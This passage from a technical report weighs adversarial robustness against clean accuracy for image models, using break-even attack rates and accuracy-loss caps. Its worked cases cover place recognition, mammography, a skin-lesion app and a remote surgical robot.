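- for the lowest expected cost, the version with the smallest C_j(p);
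- for the best worst case, the version whose largest C_j(p) is smallest when p can be anything from 0 to P, the highest attack rate the developer considers plausible;
- for capped loss, the version with the highest r_j among those with A_0 − A_j ≤ b, where A_0 is the standard version's clean accuracy and b is the cap.

Minimising expected cost would be the obvious choice if the attack rate, p, were known. Preparing for the worst case only partly avoids this problem, because the developer must still choose P, the highest attack rate to consider. Expected cost, C_j(p), is linear in p, so it is largest at one end of the range, normally at P because models make more errors under attack. The developer is then minimising expected cost at P. If P is 100%, clean accuracy no longer counts. The developer in the example would choose the mildly robust version if P were 10%, because at that attack rate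 it would be right 88.2% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the standard version.

A less strict approach is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is how much more the chosen version costs than the one that would have cost least. With only two versions, this favours the robust one if P is more than twice the break-even rate.

Capping the loss of clean accuracy is the easiest approach to apply because the developer can measure everything it requires. But it ignores how much robustness the developer gets in return. With a 2-point cap, a developer would give up 1.9 points of clean accuracy to gain a single point under attack. The break-even condition can prevent this if it is used to set the cap. Solving it for the clean accuracy lost gives

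b = P/(1 − P) × (c_a/c_n) × (r − s)

where r and s are the robust and standard models' accuracy under attack. If P is 0.1%, an error under attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, and the robust model gains 50 points, the cap is 0.5 points. A robust model that stays within this cap has no higher expected cost than the standard one if attacks reach the rate P. If attacks are rarer, it may still cost more.

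### Caps and non-inferiority margins

Medical researchers have long used such caps in clinical trials. A new treatment may be cheaper or have fewer side effects than the old one but work slightly less well. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand the largest loss of effectiveness they will accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The new treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening had this design.

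A cap on clean loss should work the same way. A robust model should qualify only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its loss is below the cap. Suppose a developer tests two programs on 1,000 mammograms that show cancer. The standard program detects 50 cancers that the robust one misses, and the robust program detects 40 that the standard one misses. The robust program loses 1 point of sensitivity, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 2.9. With a 2-point cap, the developer would have to reject the robust program. At the same rate of disagreement, reducing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 3,500 cancers, over four times as many as occur among 100,000 women in the Swedish figures.

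A small test therefore makes the robust model less likely to pass, which is appropriate if the manufacturer has to prove that a loss is acceptable. Sensitivity and specificity need separate caps because a large fall in sensitivity barely changes overall accuracy when the disease is rare. The manufacturer should also set the caps before testing, as ISO 14971 requires it to do with its criteria for acceptable risk.

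### ARAFT: a cap applied during training

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, used a cap of this kind to decide which version of a model to keep. A robot or car can use their place-recognition models to work out where it is by finding the closest match to its camera image in a database of photographs with known locations. The main measure is recall, here the share of camera images whose closest match shows the right place. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 reduced the recall of two leading models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, to 0.2% or less.

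The team's method, ARAFT, continues the training of a finished model f₀ with a loss that has three parts:

ordinary loss + ranking loss on the altered image x′ + squared distance between f(x′) and f₀(x)

The ranking loss is high when the altered image x′ matches pictures of the wrong places better than pictures of the right one. The distance term, called the anchor, keeps the new model's description of x′ close to the original model's description of the unaltered image x. TRADES also compares an altered image with an unaltered one, but it uses the new model for both, so both outputs can drift away from the original model's outputs.

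Kira and colleagues set the cap at five points of clean recall before running any experiments. After every three rounds of training, they tested the current version on 2,000 validation images, and at the end they kept the most robust version within the cap. If none qualified, they kept the original model. They compared ARAFT with plain adversarial training, which has no anchor. The table gives the highest robust recall within each cap, averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255:

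| Model and method | 5-point cap | 10-point cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, plain adversarial training | None qualified | 21.7% | 56.1% |
| SuperVLAD, ARAFT | 47.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| BoQ, plain adversarial training | None qualified | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| BoQ, ARAFT | 55.3% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The better method depends on the cap on clean recall loss. Plain adversarial training overtook ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points of clean recall on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ. ARAFT's anchor accounted for most of the difference. Without it, no version of SuperVLAD kept its clean recall loss within five points, and the most robust version lost 11.1.

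A model can meet the five-point cap and still not be worth using. ARAFT lost 4.6 points on SuperVLAD and 4.7 on BoQ. If errors caused by attacks and ordinary errors are equally harmful, it would be worth using only if attackers altered at least about 9% of images for SuperVLAD or 8% for BoQ. The cap makes sense for someone who expects attacks that often or considers them much more harmful than ordinary errors.

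The cap also held only for images like those in the validation set. On photographs of Pittsburgh, ARAFT lost 1.6 and 2.5 points, but on two collections with large changes in season and lighting it lost between 17 and 24. Some of this loss came from the additional training itself, since a version of SuperVLAD trained further without attacks lost 6.5 points on one of those collections. Kira and colleagues advise users to measure the loss on data from where they will use the model. For a hospital, that means checking separately for each scanner and site that the loss stays within the cap.

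### Break-even rates for medical images and a surgical robot

Mouton and colleagues' experiments provide the figures needed to calculate break-even rates for two kinds of medical image. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue slides, robust training lowered clean accuracy by 12.47 points. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the robust network was right 57.45% of the time, while the standard one was almost always wrong. Dividing 12.47 by 57.45 gives a break-even rate of 0.217 attacked images for every ordinary one, or 17.8% of all images. The simpler model of Raff and colleagues, in which attacks have no effect on the robust network, gives 14.1%.

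| Images | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy gained under attack | Break-even rate, equal costs | If errors under attack cost 10 times as much | If they cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 12.5 points | 57.5 points | 17.8% | 2.1% | 0.22% |
| Retinal scans | 10.3 points | 59.0 points | 14.9% | 1.7% | 0.17% |

Even if an error under attack were 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, attackers would have to alter roughly one image in 500. The smallest accuracy loss in the five collections was about 2 points. With that loss, attackers would have to alter about 3% of images if both kinds of error were equally bad. These rates are based on balanced accuracy, so they would be different in a hospital where some diagnoses are rare.

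Robust training looks much worse for the surgical policy that Jin and colleagues tested on debridement. Training with TRADES lowered the policy's success rate by 60 points in ordinary use and raised it by only 20 points when the attacker computed a new alteration for each frame. It would therefore improve the overall success rate only if more than 75% of operations were attacked in this way.

The fixed pattern and the lighting-like attack have no break-even rate, because TRADES didn't raise the success rate under either. Counting an error under attack as ten times as serious lowers the 75% break-even rate to 23%, but an attacker free to choose would use the lighting-like attack. The 75% is also based on only two successes in ten attempts with the TRADES policy, compared with none for the standard policy. If TRADES gave no protection, both successes would still have come from the TRADES policy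 by chance about one time in four.

### Case 1: breast screening inside a hospital network

For a hospital that reads mammograms from its own scanners on a closed network, the most serious threat is an employee or intruder who alters archived images so that the program misses cancers. No hospital has confirmed such an attack, so suppose that attackers hide at most one cancer in 5,000. At Swedish rates of disease, that is one attack for every 625,000 women screened. Suppose also that a hidden cancer does ten times as much harm as an ordinary miss, and that a robust program would detect half the cancers that attackers hid from the standard one. The cap on lost sensitivity is then 0.1 percentage points, or fewer than one additional missed cancer per 100,000 women screened.

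This cap rules out ordinary adversarial training, which has usually lowered accuracy by several points. It is also too small to verify, because at the rate of disagreement in the earlier example, a developer would need about 350,000 mammograms with cancer to check it. The hospital should therefore use the most accurate program available. If two are equally accurate, it should choose the one that is harder to attack.

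The hospital should focus on protecting the images with signatures, encryption and access controls. Radiologists should record their own impression before they see the program's answer, at least for a sample of cases. Staff could also compare some archived images with copies kept on the scanners, which would reveal invisible alterations.

Evidence of real attacks would change the decision. A robust program that lost one percentage point of sensitivity would become worthwhile if attackers hid about one cancer in 500, again counting each hidden cancer as ten times as bad as an ordinary miss. The hospital could also use a robust program only for images from outside the hospital, or ask a second radiologist to read them.

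### Case 2: a skin-lesion app

A phone app that checks moles is harder to protect because its users supply the photographs. Someone who wants honest advice has no reason to alter a picture, so the limit on accuracy loss should be close to zero for an app that only gives advice. The threat grows when money depends on the diagnosis. A clinic might fake disease to get paid for removing moles, and a life insurance applicant might make a melanoma look harmless.

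In experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, the best robust network for skin images was about 6 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best standard one. If the robust network were 70 points more accurate under attack, and all errors were equally harmful, the two would do equally well overall when attackers altered about 8% of photographs. If an unnecessary mole removal does a tenth as much harm as a missed melanoma, and attackers only make benign moles look cancerous, this break-even rate rises to 46%.

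If the app's developer expects attackers to alter up to 2% of photographs, and counts all errors equally because some attackers may hide melanomas, the cap is 1.4 points. The developer should apply it to the loss in melanoma sensitivity at the specificity the app will use, and measure that loss on photographs of different skin tones, taken with many phones and in different lighting.

Adversarial training with a 6-point loss would lose four times as much accuracy as this cap allows. A mixture of a standard and a robust model might do better, although MixedNUTS still lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10. A network trained to resist only very small changes might also qualify. The developer should test several versions of these and choose the most robust one within the cap, but on present evidence the accurate model may be the only one that qualifies. Training on varied photographs should come first,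 because poor lighting and unfamiliar phones will affect far more users than attackers will.

Most of the protection against fraud then has to come from other measures. The insurer should require a laboratory report on the tissue before it pays for a removal. The developer can run the model on its own servers, because an attacker could extract the weights from a user's phone. It can also limit how many pictures each account can submit. Accepting only photographs taken inside the app would make it harder to submit altered files, though someone could still photograph an altered print.

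Assuming equal costs, the robust network would be the better choice if the insurer paid without a laboratory report and audits found that more than about 8% of photographs were altered. If the audits found almost no alterations, the developer could lower the cap and stop looking for a robust version.

### Case 3: a remote surgical policy

In the third case, a learned policy moves a robot's instruments while a surgeon supervises from another city. Jin and colleagues recount that in 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line. Newer systems use commercial 5G and fibre connections, which more people can access. Researchers have already intercepted a surgeon's commands to a robot whose communication protocol didn't verify the sender. The main threat is someone who alters the video in transit to the policy.

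The cap on accuracy loss has to be very low because failures add up over an operation. Suppose a standard policy succeeds at 99.9% of steps. If the steps are independent, it completes 98.3% of 17-step operations. If the hospital accepts at most one additional failure per 100 operations, which is already a lot, the success rate per step can fall by only 0.06 points. Even the half-point loss that Guo and colleagues measured for π₀ in simulation would be too large, because a loss of that size at every step would lower the success rate for the whole operation from 98.3% to about 90%.

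For now, the surgeon should control the robot by hand, because the policies that Jin and colleagues tested were far from ready for patients. If someone develops a safe enough policy, the hospital should use the version that succeeds most often in ordinary operation. It should also protect the video with a signature on each frame, which would reveal even the attack that resembles a change in lighting.

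Each frame should also carry a signed timestamp so that the system can reject late or repeated frames. A delay check alone would catch only slow attacks. Computing a new alteration for each frame took between 84 milliseconds and more than 5 seconds, depending on the policy, but the attack that resembles a lighting change took 4 to 20 milliseconds. The robot also needs fixed limits on force and speed, a safe way to stop and a surgical team beside the patient.

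The camera itself must produce the signature, because a signature can't reveal changes made before signing. If the hospital can't arrange this, it has more reason to use a robust policy. That policy would still have to stay within the cap and work against the lighting-like attack, and no surgical policy has yet done either.
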